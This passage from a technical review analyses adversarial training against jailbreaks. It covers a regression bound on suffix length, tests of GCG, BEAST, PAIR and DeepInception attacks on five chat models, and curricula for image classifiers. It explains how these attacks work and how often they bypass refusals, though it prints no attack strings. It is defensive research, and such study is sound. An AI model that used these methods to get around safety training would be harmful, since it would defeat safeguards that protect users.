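Here R is half the expected squared error under the worst attack, and the subscripts indicate the length at which to evaluate Γ and ψ. A corollary simplifies the bound under further assumptions. Neither suffix may be longer than some fixed multiple of N, the entries of Λ must not grow too large, and ε must be of order √d. With Λ = I, √d is about the length of a typical input, so the attacker can move an example by roughly its whole length. The bound then becomes

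$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^{2}}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^{2}\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^{2}}{M_{\text{train}}^{4}}\right)$$

The fraction in the last term is the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so it equals 1 for any test suffix length if the developer trains at length √M_test. This is the basis for the claim that training at order √M is enough.

### The bound in numbers

The following figures are calculated from the theorem and do not appear in the paper. They use Λ = I, d = 10, N = 100 and ε² = 10, which simplifies the bound to 20 × (1 + g(M_test)/g(M_train)²). The third column shows the exact error without an attack.

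| Training length | Weight a | Error without an attack | Bound at test length 20 | Bound at test length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversarial training) | 0.90 | 0.5 | 83 | 443 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.3 | 41 | 160 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 25 | 55 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.6 | 20 | 21 |

For example, g(20) is 3.87 and g(100) is 26.06, so the bound for training at 20 and testing at 100 is 20 × (1 + 26.06/3.87²), or about 55.

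Training at suffix length 10, the square root of 100, lowers the bound at test length 100 from 443 to 160. Training at length 20 lowers it to 55, and training at the full length of 100 lowers it to 21. Training on short suffixes therefore helps in this example, but training at length 10 leaves the bound more than seven times as high as training at the full length does.

A model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero has an error of ½Tr(Λ), which is 5 here, and no attack can change its prediction. The theorem's bound never falls below 2Tr(Λ), or 20, so it cannot show that the trained model does better under attack than one that has learned nothing. The factor of four comes from the inequality used to build the surrogate. The trained model may still be good, because its error can be far below the upper bound.

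The bound also fails to penalise shrinking the weights. While proving the theorem, Fu and colleagues drop a negative term that lowers the bound when predictions are correct. Without it, the bound falls whenever the weights shrink, so it is lowest for the longest training suffix at every test length, including zero. Yet the third column shows that the model trained at 100 has an error of 4.6 without an attack, nearly as high as always predicting zero. Restoring the term makes the bound at test length 20 equal to 15 for the model trained at 20 and 19 for the model trained at 100, which reverses their ranking.

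### The term that remains

Training at suffix length √M removes M from the last term of the corollary but leaves N². The assumptions prevent the suffix from growing much longer than the original prompt, so N must grow with M, and the remaining term grows at least as fast as M².

For a longer prompt, with N = 10,000, a test length of 10,000 and the other values unchanged, the bound is 539 without adversarial training and 529 after training at a length of 100, the square root of the test length. The bound barely falls because 100 attacked examples make up only 1% of the training prompt, too few to shrink the weights much. Training at 2,000, the same share of this prompt as 20 was of the shorter one, gives a bound of 56, close to the earlier 55. In this regime, the training length has to grow in proportion to the test length.

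If N stays at 100 instead, the theorem's bound levels off, because the attacker's share of the prompt cannot exceed 100%. Training at 20 then keeps the bound below 155 for any test length. Neither case singles out a square root. Because of shrinkage, the theorem gives a good reason to expect robustness to carry over between lengths, but it gives only a weak reason to choose √M as the training length.

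### Tests on five chat models

The experiments used Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all open models trained to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues trained six versions of each model, one each on suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. They found the suffixes with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient-guided search from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Training lasted 125 steps, each using eight harmful requests with adversarial suffixes and 56 ordinary instructions. It changed only a small set of weights added to the attention layers.

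They then attacked each version on 100 harmful requests, using suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 tokens. The model answered each request ten times, and the attack counted as successful if a judge model rated any answer harmful. This is a demanding test, and the search for each GCG suffix was also longer than in training, at 500 steps instead of 150.

Besides GCG, the tests included four other suffix attacks: BEAST, AmpleGCG, GCQ and one of several attacks called AutoDAN. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes. This is the paper's most useful practical result, and it does not depend on the theorem.

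For each model, Fu and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction by correlating the success rate with √M_test / M_train across the 48 combinations of training and test length. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

| Model | Correlation under GCG | Correlation under BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
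| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The relation is strong for every model when GCG is used for both training and testing. It nearly disappears for Mistral and Llama-3 when they are tested with BEAST, a faster search that does not use gradients. Training on GCG suffixes still kept BEAST's success rate on those two models at or below 50%. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may generalize poorly to unseen ones and that developers might need to train on several.

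The published p-values, some as small as 10⁻²¹, overstate the certainty because the 48 points for each model are far from independent. They come from only six training runs, and every test reuses the same 100 requests. The paper also doesn't report how much its results vary across repeated training runs.

The relation does not depend on training with GCG. When Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on BEAST suffixes instead, the correlations under GCG attacks were 0.91 and 0.88. Training on 30-token suffixes cut success rates from nearly 100% to around 20% in each case.

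### Five tokens and twenty tokens

A correlation can hide a great deal, and individual success rates are more informative. The clearest set comes from Vicuna-13B, a larger model, under GCG attacks:

| Test length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Trained at 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
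| Trained at 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

Training on 5-token suffixes gives the model little protection against longer ones. Its attack success rate rises from 11% at 5 tokens to around 70% at 100 and 120. The model trained on 20-token suffixes is as robust at 120 tokens as it is at 20. Both results fit the general claim that the training length matters but need not match the test length.

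The results do not support using √M to choose a training length. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, so training on 5-token suffixes should be enough to protect against 20-token ones if the constant factor is one. But 20-token attacks succeed 30% of the time against the model trained this way, compared with 11% against the model trained on 20-token suffixes. The factor would have to be larger than one, and the theorem gives no usable value for it. A developer could estimate it from tests at several lengths, but those tests would already show which training length works.

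A method that does not train on suffixes can also give stable protection across lengths. The same experiments included Circuit Breakers as a comparison, which disrupts a model's internal representations as it starts to produce harmful content. Across all eight suffix lengths, GCG succeeded against it 20% to 28% of the time on Mistral-7B and 3% to 7% on Llama-3-8B. Training on 20-token suffixes protected Mistral better, with GCG succeeding 6% to 11% of the time. For Llama-3, the two defences performed similarly.

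### Whether the data point to a square root

If success depends only on √M_test / M_train, combinations with the same ratio should have the same success rate. The ratio is 0.447 for training at 5 tokens and testing at 5, training at 10 and testing at 20, and training at 20 and testing at 80. For Vicuna-13B, the first combination has a success rate of 11% and the third has 6%. A difference of five requests out of 100 could easily be chance, so these results are compatible with the prediction. The table has no model trained at 10 tokens, so the second combination remains unchecked.

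Agreement at one ratio is weak evidence, because many other formulas would fit too. The sixteen results for the two adversarially trained versions of Vicuna-13B allow a rough comparison. These correlations are calculated here from the published success rates:

| Quantity compared with the success rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| √M_test / M_train | 0.97 |
| log(M_test) / M_train | 0.97 |
| √M_test / M_train² | 0.98 |
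| M_test / M_train | 0.90 |
| M_test² / M_train⁴, as in the corollary | 0.85 |

A logarithm fits as well as a square root, and dividing by the square of the training length fits slightly better. The quantity in the corollary fits worst. This comparison uses only two training lengths from one model, so it cannot identify the right formula, but it shows that a correlation of 0.9 or more is not specific to the square root. A better test would use the full set of 48 results for each of the five smaller models, compare several formulas, and check their predictions on training lengths left out of the fit.

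Much of the correlation probably arises because models trained on very short suffixes do badly against long ones, while models trained on suffixes of 20 tokens or more do fairly well at all tested lengths. Almost any such formula would capture this difference. In the Vicuna-13B row for 20-token training, the ratio rises almost fivefold from left to right, yet the success rate falls slightly.

Other published results contradict the ratio more directly. The ratio predicts that training Mistral-7B on 30-token suffixes should protect it against BEAST better than training on 20-token suffixes. But BEAST succeeded more often after the 30-token training at all eight test lengths, with an average success rate of 18% compared with 10%. Each average comes from a single trained model, so part of this difference may be due to variation between runs.

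### When the test suffix is shorter

The paper mostly discusses longer suffixes, but its tables also contain some evidence on whether training on long suffixes protects against shorter ones. Attacks with 5-token suffixes succeeded 12% of the time against the Vicuna-13B trained on 20-token suffixes, and 11% of the time against the one trained on 5-token suffixes. In this case, training at four times the length did not measurably reduce robustness to the shorter attack.

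Here are some of the results for two other models, including every published test length below the training length:

| Model and attack | Training length | Test at 5 | Test at 10 | Test at 20 | Test at 40 | Test at 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 20 | 8% | 11% | 7% | 6% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 30 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 20 | 5% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
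| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 30 | 11% | 9% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, BEAST | 20 | 11% | 8% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, BEAST | 30 | 12% | 13% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B, BEAST | 20 | 10% | 12% | 4% | 13% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B, BEAST | 30 | 19% | 15% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

Success rates stay under 20% for suffixes shorter than the training length, so most of the protection extends to them. However, the shortest suffixes should have the lowest success rates according to the ratio, and several rows show the opposite. The largest difference under GCG is for Llama-3-8B trained at 30 tokens, which failed on 11 of the 100 requests with 5-token suffixes but on only one with 120-token suffixes. The model may really be weaker against short suffixes, since they are not a subset of the long ones. Alternatively, the search may have missed long suffixes that work, because it ran for the same number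 of steps at every length.

On its own, this difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is the largest of several and comes from one training run. That is too little evidence to conclude that training on longer suffixes weakens protection against short ones, though it is enough to justify testing short lengths separately. The tests also leave out the harmful request with no suffix, since they start at 5 tokens.

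### Attacks without a suffix, and the costs

The training also reduced the success of two attacks that do not append a suffix. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed role-playing story, succeeded on 76% of requests to the original Vicuna-7B, 39% after training on 5-token suffixes, 15% after 10-token suffixes and none after 20-token suffixes. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on 5-token suffixes lowered the rate from 89% to zero.

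DeepInception has no suffix, so suffix length cannot explain these results. Training on longer suffixes seems to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general. This resembles the shrinkage in the regression problem, where a single change protects against attacks of every length, but nobody has shown that a similar change happens inside the chat models, so the comparison is only an analogy.

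PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the request to get past another's refusals, was harder to stop. Short-suffix training lowered its success rate from 84% to around 50% on Vicuna-7B and from 71% to around 25% on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on longer suffixes brought little further improvement, so developers cannot rely on it to close the remaining gap against this kind of attack.

A general readiness to refuse could also make a model less useful. Fu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to compare the trained models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The trained models' answers won close to half the comparisons or more, but fewer than the original models' answers did. This measures general usefulness, but not how often the models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The regression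 theory offers little guidance on usefulness because it leaves out the training term for ordinary instructions. Fu and colleagues argue that this omission has little effect on their analysis, which covers only attacked prompts, but it means the theory can't show a developer how much shrinkage would worsen ordinary answers.

Using short suffixes saved a moderate amount of training time. Training at 50 tokens took up to about 20 hours, 30% to 60% longer than training at 20 or 30 tokens, so the shorter runs would have taken roughly 12 to 15 hours. Perturbing the numerical representations of tokens instead of searching over text takes less compute. Fu (2026) analyses this approach with a similar regression model in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*.

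## The view that training should move through or mix several strengths

Training on the largest perturbation and training on short suffixes both fix one attack strength for the whole run. A third approach varies the strength, either by raising it as training proceeds (a curriculum) or by mixing several strengths throughout. Developers may do this to make a model robust to an attack that is too strong for it to learn to resist if used from the first step, or to get good accuracy across a range of strengths. Tests at the target strength can show whether the first aim has succeeded, but the second requires tests at intermediate strengths, which many studies omit.

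### Why a strong attack can stop learning

An invented example with one number as input shows the problem. The input is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The model multiplies it by a weight w and predicts the class from the sign of the result. For positive w, an attacker who can move the input by ε reduces the score of the correct class from w to w(1 − ε). Under logistic loss, increasing w from zero lowers the loss at a rate of (1 − ε)/2, which is 0.5 without an attack and 0.05 at ε = 0.9. The first training steps are therefore a tenth as large at ε = 0.9, even though any positive w still classifies every attacked input correctly. Above ε = 1, moving w away from zero in either direction raises the loss, so the best weight is zero and the model ignores its input.

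Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove that linear classifiers with more than two classes also end up ignoring the input when ε is large enough. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but they saw similar behaviour in experiments. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, networks trained with a large ε had small gradients, and their weights stayed close to their random starting values. A network can also get stuck permanently. Perturbations can't change the output of a neuron that gives zero for every input, so adversarial training favours such "dead" neurons. If a whole layer dies, no gradient reaches the layers before it, and the network gives every image the same answer.

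Strong attacks also make it harder for the weights to settle late in training. A tiny change in the weights can make the worst perturbation jump to another part of the norm ball, which abruptly changes the gradient. The largest possible jump grows in proportion to ε. In the experiments, the gradients at the end of training were larger for larger ε, so the weights kept moving.

A curriculum deals with the early difficulty by letting the model learn the task while the attack is weak. In the invented example, a positive weight learned at ε = 0 is still correct at ε = 0.9. Liu and colleagues raised ε from about zero to its target over a warm-up period, either linearly or along a cosine curve. On MNIST with a target of 0.4, the linear warm-up raised robust accuracy under PGD from 91.4% to 93.3%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised an 18-layer network's robust accuracy from 45.0% to 46.5% and left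 clean accuracy almost unchanged. For a VGG network, robust accuracy hardly changed, but clean accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%.

These gains are modest, and they came in settings where training at a constant ε already worked. Liu and colleagues obtained a larger gain by restarting the schedule twice and combining the three models saved along the way, but most of it came from combining models. Three combined 18-layer models trained at a constant ε reached 51.0%, and the warm-up added less than half a point. All of these tests were at zero or the target ε, so they don't measure robustness at strengths in between.

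A similar result holds for noise added to a network's weights instead of its inputs. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026), gradually increasing the noise during training gave better accuracy than constant noise at every tested noise level, and the advantage grew with the noise.

### Building on a model trained at a smaller ε

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that adversarial training on MNIST from random weights could not reduce the training loss once ε exceeded about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference. They then took a network trained at 0.3 and trained it at 0.4 for five more epochs, or passes through the data. This model classified 90% of test images correctly under attack at 0.4 and 94% at 0.3. A model trained only at 0.3 scored 15% at 0.4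 and 91% at 0.3.

They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, starting from a model trained at 8/255:

| Training ε | Unaltered images | Test at 8/255 | Test at 16/255 | Test at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

A curriculum can make training at a large ε possible even when the gains don't justify the losses. The second stage at 16/255 improved robustness at both 8/255 and 16/255 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points. The second stage at 32/255 greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images and at 8/255, but raised it from 18% to 24% at 16/255 and from 1% to 16% at 32/255, where always predicting the same class would score 10%.

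The figures for the single-ε models come from earlier papers, and the two-stage models had extra training. These differences may explain the small, three-point gap at 8/255, but the rise from 15% to 90% on MNIST is too large for them to explain.

Shaeiri and colleagues measured the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones to see why the starting point matters. When training started from random weights, the loss at a large ε did not fall steadily along this line, so gradient descent could easily fail to reach a low loss. The loss curve was close to a simple bowl shape when training started from an adversarially trained model. The loss at the original, smaller ε also stayed low along that line, which suggests the model kept its earlier robustness while it learned to resist larger perturbations.

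Starting from weights produced by ordinary training did not help. On MNIST, raising ε by 0.01 per epoch from zero to 0.4 worked slightly better than the two-stage method, with 91% accuracy at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, every gradual schedule tested led to poor robust accuracy or overfitting. Training does not always fail at the same ε. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a different small network on MNIST at a constant ε of 0.4 and got over 90% accuracy under PGD.

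Shaeiri and colleagues also continued training at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same grey and no model can do much better than chance. The resulting model still scored 80% against the attack used in training, but mostly because that attack was weak. A stronger attack with 1,000 smaller steps reduced the score to 30%, and an attack that followed the gradient instead of only its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The same stronger attacks did not significantly lower the score of the model trained up to 0.4, so this finding does not undermine the main result.

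### Milder examples inside the same ball

A developer can also keep ε large and weaken the search for perturbations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, point out that PGD keeps perturbing an image after the model has misclassified it. This can push cat images deep into the region the model classifies as dogs, and dog images deep into the region it classifies as cats. The model then has to learn labels for two thoroughly mixed groups.

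Friendly adversarial training stops PGD as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. Early in training, a few small steps are enough to cause an error. As the model becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps, so the training examples become harder without a preset schedule.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training of an 18-layer network largely failed once ε exceeded about 0.06 (15/255). Friendly training still worked at larger values, although the version with three extra steps got worse above 0.09 (23/255). Because both methods allowed perturbations of the same maximum size, this supports the explanation that overly damaging examples block learning.

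A larger network gave these results in tests at 8/255:

| Friendly training at | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

Friendly training at twice the test strength gained 3.7 points under PGD, more than ordinary adversarial training gained from any increase in ε. However, the training examples can be much weaker than the stated ε. If PGD fools the model after moving the pixels by 3/255, the example stays at about 3/255 even when the limit is 16/255. The gain also depends on the method and the attack. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues combined friendly training with TRADES, doubling ε gained 1.1 points under PGD and only 0.1 under C&W, an attack with a different loss function. Their main experiments tested CIFAR-10 models only at zero, 8/255 and 16/255, too few strengths to show a full robustness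 curve.

### Epsilon-Scheduling

The most thorough test of a curriculum involved fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a new task. Most publicly available image models have had no adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned six such models: the transformers ViT and Swin, the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, and versions of ViT and ConvNeXt trained on captioned images with a method called CLIP. The five tasks were to identify bird species, dog breeds, car models, aircraft variants and everyday objects from the Caltech256 collection.

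In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. During 50 epochs of fine-tuning at a fixed ε of 4/255, it began to rise only around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on the cars and after epoch 30 on the aircraft. Ngnawé and colleagues call this delayed task adaptation. Longer delays went with worse final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%. This may be because a late start leaves less time to learn the task, but the researchers leave open whether other causes contribute.

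Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, sets the strength at epoch t as follows, where ε_g is the target:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the model trains on unaltered images for 12 epochs, on steadily stronger attacks for the next 25, and on full-strength attacks for the last 13. The researchers chose these values from the training curves of Swin on the aircraft dataset, the most severe failure, and then used them in all experiments.

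They evaluated each model at zero, at the target and at every step of 1/255 in between. From these scores they estimated expected robustness, the average over the whole range:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon$$

For a target of 4/255, the estimate is (½A₀ + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + ½A₄)/4, where A₃, for example, is accuracy at 3/255. Here are four of the 30 combinations of model and task at that target:

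| Model and task | Training | Unaltered images | Test at 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | Fixed | 7.7% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| | Scheduled | 73.8% | 32.0% | 53.8% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | Fixed | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| | Scheduled | 90.9% | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| Swin, Caltech256 | Fixed | 80.0% | 57.2% | 69.2% |
| | Scheduled | 85.4% | 56.4% | 72.0% |
| ViT, dogs | Fixed | 56.4% | 20.0% | 36.9% |
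| | Scheduled | 70.7% | 15.7% | 41.6% |

In the first two cases, the model trained at a fixed strength barely learned the task, and the schedule fixed this. In the other two, fixed-strength training worked, and the schedule raised accuracy against weak attacks but lowered it against strong ones. On the dogs, ViT lost 4.3 points at the target strength but gained 14.3 on unaltered images, so its average rose. A developer who expected every attack to be at 4/255 would still be better off with the model trained at a fixed strength. The scheduled model scores higher on expected robustness because that measure gives equal weight to every strength from zero upwards.

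The schedule raised expected robustness in all 30 combinations at both 4/255 and 8/255. Against attacks at the target strength, fixed training did better in nine combinations at 4/255, four of them on the dogs dataset. At 8/255, where fixed training failed more often, it did better in only three, one by 0.03 points.

These results are more convincing for two reasons. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fixed training and reused it for the schedule, so any advantage from tuning went to fixed training. They also ran AutoAttack on Swin for the aircraft and car datasets, and the scheduled models scored at most 1.2 points lower at the target strength than under the weaker attack used elsewhere.

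### Separating order from variety

A schedule lowers the average strength during training and also puts the strengths in a particular order. Epsilon-Scheduling averages half the target over its 50 epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing ε at random for each epoch, uniformly between zero and the target, which gives the same average in no particular order. Together with their tests of other timings, this makes it possible to separate the two effects for Swin on the cars at 4/255:

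| Strength during training | Unaltered images | Test at 4/255 | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4/255 | 60.2% | 29.7% | 44.7% |
| Random between 0 and 4/255 | 70.9% | 35.3% | 54.7% |
| Steady rise over all 50 epochs | 82.3% | 40.3% | 64.0% |
| Zero until epoch 12, then rising until epoch 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
| Zero until epoch 12, then rising until epoch 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% | 67.1% |
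| Zero until epoch 12, then 4/255 at once | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The random draw and the steady rise cover nearly the same strengths equally often, yet the steady rise scores 9.3 points higher in expected robustness. Most of this difference must come from the order, apart from any variation between runs. Ngnawé and colleagues explain that random draws are likely to include strong attacks early, when they do the most damage. The random draw still beats fixed training by 10 points, so lowering the average strength or adding variety also helps here. (A second table in the paper gives slightly higher robust scores for fixed training, but the ranking is the same.)

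On Caltech256, where training at a fixed strength already works, the order of strengths matters much less. Swin's expected robustness was 69.2% with a fixed strength, 70.3% with strengths drawn at random and 72.0% with the schedule.

The last row of the table fits Shaeiri and colleagues' finding that weights from ordinary training are a poor starting point for large perturbations. After 12 epochs without attacks, jumping straight to full-strength attacks destroyed what Swin had learned, and the model never recovered. Increasing the attacks gradually to the same strength, from the same starting point, gave good results.

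The timing also changes the balance between weak and strong attacks. When ε began to rise at epoch 5 and reached its target at epoch 25, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 5.4 points higher than under the standard schedule, and clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower. The standard schedule is therefore one of several reasonable choices, and a developer who cares most about robustness at the target strength should reach that strength earlier.

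The schedule is less useful when the pretrained model is already robust. It raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt on the aircraft at 8/255 from 74.7% to 78.0%, but cut its robust accuracy from 48.0% to 36.5% and its expected robustness from 62.2% to 57.1%. But it raised the expected robustness of a robust Swin on the cars from 50.6% to 63.9%. Ngnawé and colleagues also cite earlier work on training from scratch in which a gradual warm-up helped vision transformers but helped residual networks little. Curricula seem to help most when a strong attack would otherwise prevent the model from learning the task, and much less when training at a fixed strength already works.

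### A different strength for each image

A developer can also choose ε separately for each image, instead of changing it over time for all of them. Cheng and colleagues do this to address their objection to a uniformly large ε. Every image starts with an ε of zero. Each time training reaches an image, the attacker tries an ε that is 0.005 larger. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger value; otherwise it keeps the old one. No image's ε goes above 8/255.

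The method also softens the labels by moving weight from the correct class to a random mixture of all classes. The weight moved increases with the image's ε, up to about 31% at 8/255. Cheng and colleagues tested their models from zero to 0.07, or about 18/255, and reported higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and TRADES across that range. But when they removed the soft labels and kept only the individual strengths, robust accuracy did not improve significantly. The results support the combination but provide little evidence for using individual strengths alone. One of their models also scored 73.4% under PGD at 8/255 but 61.9% under C&W, so PGD had overestimated its robustness by at least 11 points.

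Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, use a formula instead of a search:

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha d_i}$$

Here d_i is the probability that the model gives the correct class for image i minus the highest probability that it gives any other class. With α = 0.58, a confidently correct image gets an ε of about 14/255 and a confidently wrong one about 4.5/255. Because a large ε can block early learning, the first 80 of 110 epochs use 4/255 for every image. A 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 gave these results under PGD:

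| Training | Unaltered | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.2% | 64.5% | 56.1% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| Individual strengths | 86.8% | 67.1% | 59.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% |

The new method gained between 2.5 and 3.5 points at every tested strength above zero, and 2.2 points under AutoAttack at 8/255. There are no results between zero and 6/255, so its advantage against weak attacks is unknown.

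The new method uses both a warm-up and a separate attack strength for each image, so either or both could have caused the gain. Without the warm-up, it still scored 53.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training, but its clean accuracy fell to 84.4%, so the warm-up mainly preserved clean accuracy. The remaining improvement could come from matching the strength to the image, or simply from training on many images at more than 8/255. Training on every image at the same larger ε after the same warm-up would separate these explanations, but Fakorede and colleagues did not include that comparison.

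Their results for an earlier method, MMA, are a further reason for caution. MMA searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image and trains at that size. The trained model scored 57.1% under PGD but only 44.5% under AutoAttack, well below ordinary adversarial training. Setting a separate strength for each image can thus help or hurt, depending on how the developer chooses the strengths and which attack is used to test the model.

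### Interpolation that does not vary the strength

Several methods described as interpolation or mixing do not train at intermediate strengths. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) blend pairs of training images and their labels in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) average the weights of models trained against different norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a perturbation. Either method may produce a model that is robust at intermediate strengths, but only tests at those strengths can show this.

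Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, built a single network that the user can adjust after training. It may look like a network with a dial for attack strength, but the dial controls λ, the weight that training gives to attacked images:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{unaltered}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{attacked}}$$

Training pairs each image with a λ drawn from six values between 0 and 1. The network receives λ as an extra input, which scales and shifts its internal features. In an early version, the network tended to fit either the unaltered or the attacked images, regardless of λ. Using separate normalisation statistics for λ = 0 and for all other values solved this.

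On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, changing λ raised the same network's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 97.1% and lowered its robust accuracy from 62.2% to 37.3%. At values of λ not used in training, the network did about as well as separate models trained for those values. This is good evidence that one network can cover a range of compromises between clean and robust accuracy. But Wang and colleagues kept ε at 8/255 in training and testing, so they did not test intermediate attack strengths. A network that took ε as its input might generalize equally well, but that would have to be tested separately.

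Someone must also choose an adjustable network's setting before knowing whether an input has been attacked. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training* (2023) adds that conditioning a network on such a setting needs extra computation and storage and often slows the model down.

### Curricula for refusal training

The evidence for curricula described here comes from image classifiers, and Ngnawé and colleagues list language as an open question. Fu and colleagues' experiments with adversarial suffixes do not answer it, because they trained each model on a single suffix length and so provide no controlled comparison of fixed, rising and randomly mixed lengths.

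Their results also give little sign that starting with strong attacks prevents learning, which is the problem that image curricula solve. Chat models trained on 20-token or 30-token suffixes from the first step learned to refuse most attacks. A curriculum might still help with much longer suffixes, or make protection more even across lengths.

When an image curriculum moves to a larger norm ball, that ball still contains the weaker perturbations, so a model that fails against them is still failing at its current training task. A suffix curriculum may lack this advantage. Suffixes of one fixed length don't include those of another, so a model that moves from short suffixes to long ones could lose some protection against the short ones without any increase in its training loss. Mixing in short suffixes until the end of training would guard against this.

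A fair test would give every model the same number of training steps and the same amount of computation for the suffix search. The rising and random versions should each use the same suffix lengths as often as the other, so that only the order differs. The test would then evaluate every model on harmful requests with suffixes of every length, including no suffix, and on harmless requests to detect over-refusal.

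## Whether the training attack found the worst case

Training at a perturbation limit ε of 8/255 protects a model up to that limit only if the training attack comes close to finding the worst perturbation. The clearest exception is catastrophic overfitting, in which an image classifier trained with the one-step FGSM attack learns to resist that attack at the full ε but fails against smaller steps in the same direction. On a graph of accuracy against step length, this looks like a complete failure of downward transfer.

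### Collapse within a few epochs

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 13 of 200, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly dropped towards zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped. The paper then moved test images along the FGSM direction by different fractions of the full step. Before the collapse, longer steps lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, or 1.6/255, and rose as the steps got longer.

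Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) found a similar pattern in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*. They used the same architecture, dataset and ε, but trained with a version of FGSM that starts from a random point in the ball. Robustness to PGD dropped sharply at epoch 22, recovered later, and collapsed for good after epoch 71. Over three runs, the final models averaged 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.1% under 50-step PGD.

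Kim and colleagues checked for errors inside the ball by taking images that the model classified correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, and testing 100 points in between. The share of images misclassified at one or more of these points rose when robustness to PGD fell, and dropped when that robustness recovered.

### How the decision boundary bends

FGSM relies on the loss L being roughly linear near the image. If it is, the full step δ in the gradient's direction raises the loss by

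$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The increase is proportional to ε, so the longest step does the most damage and there is no need to check shorter ones.

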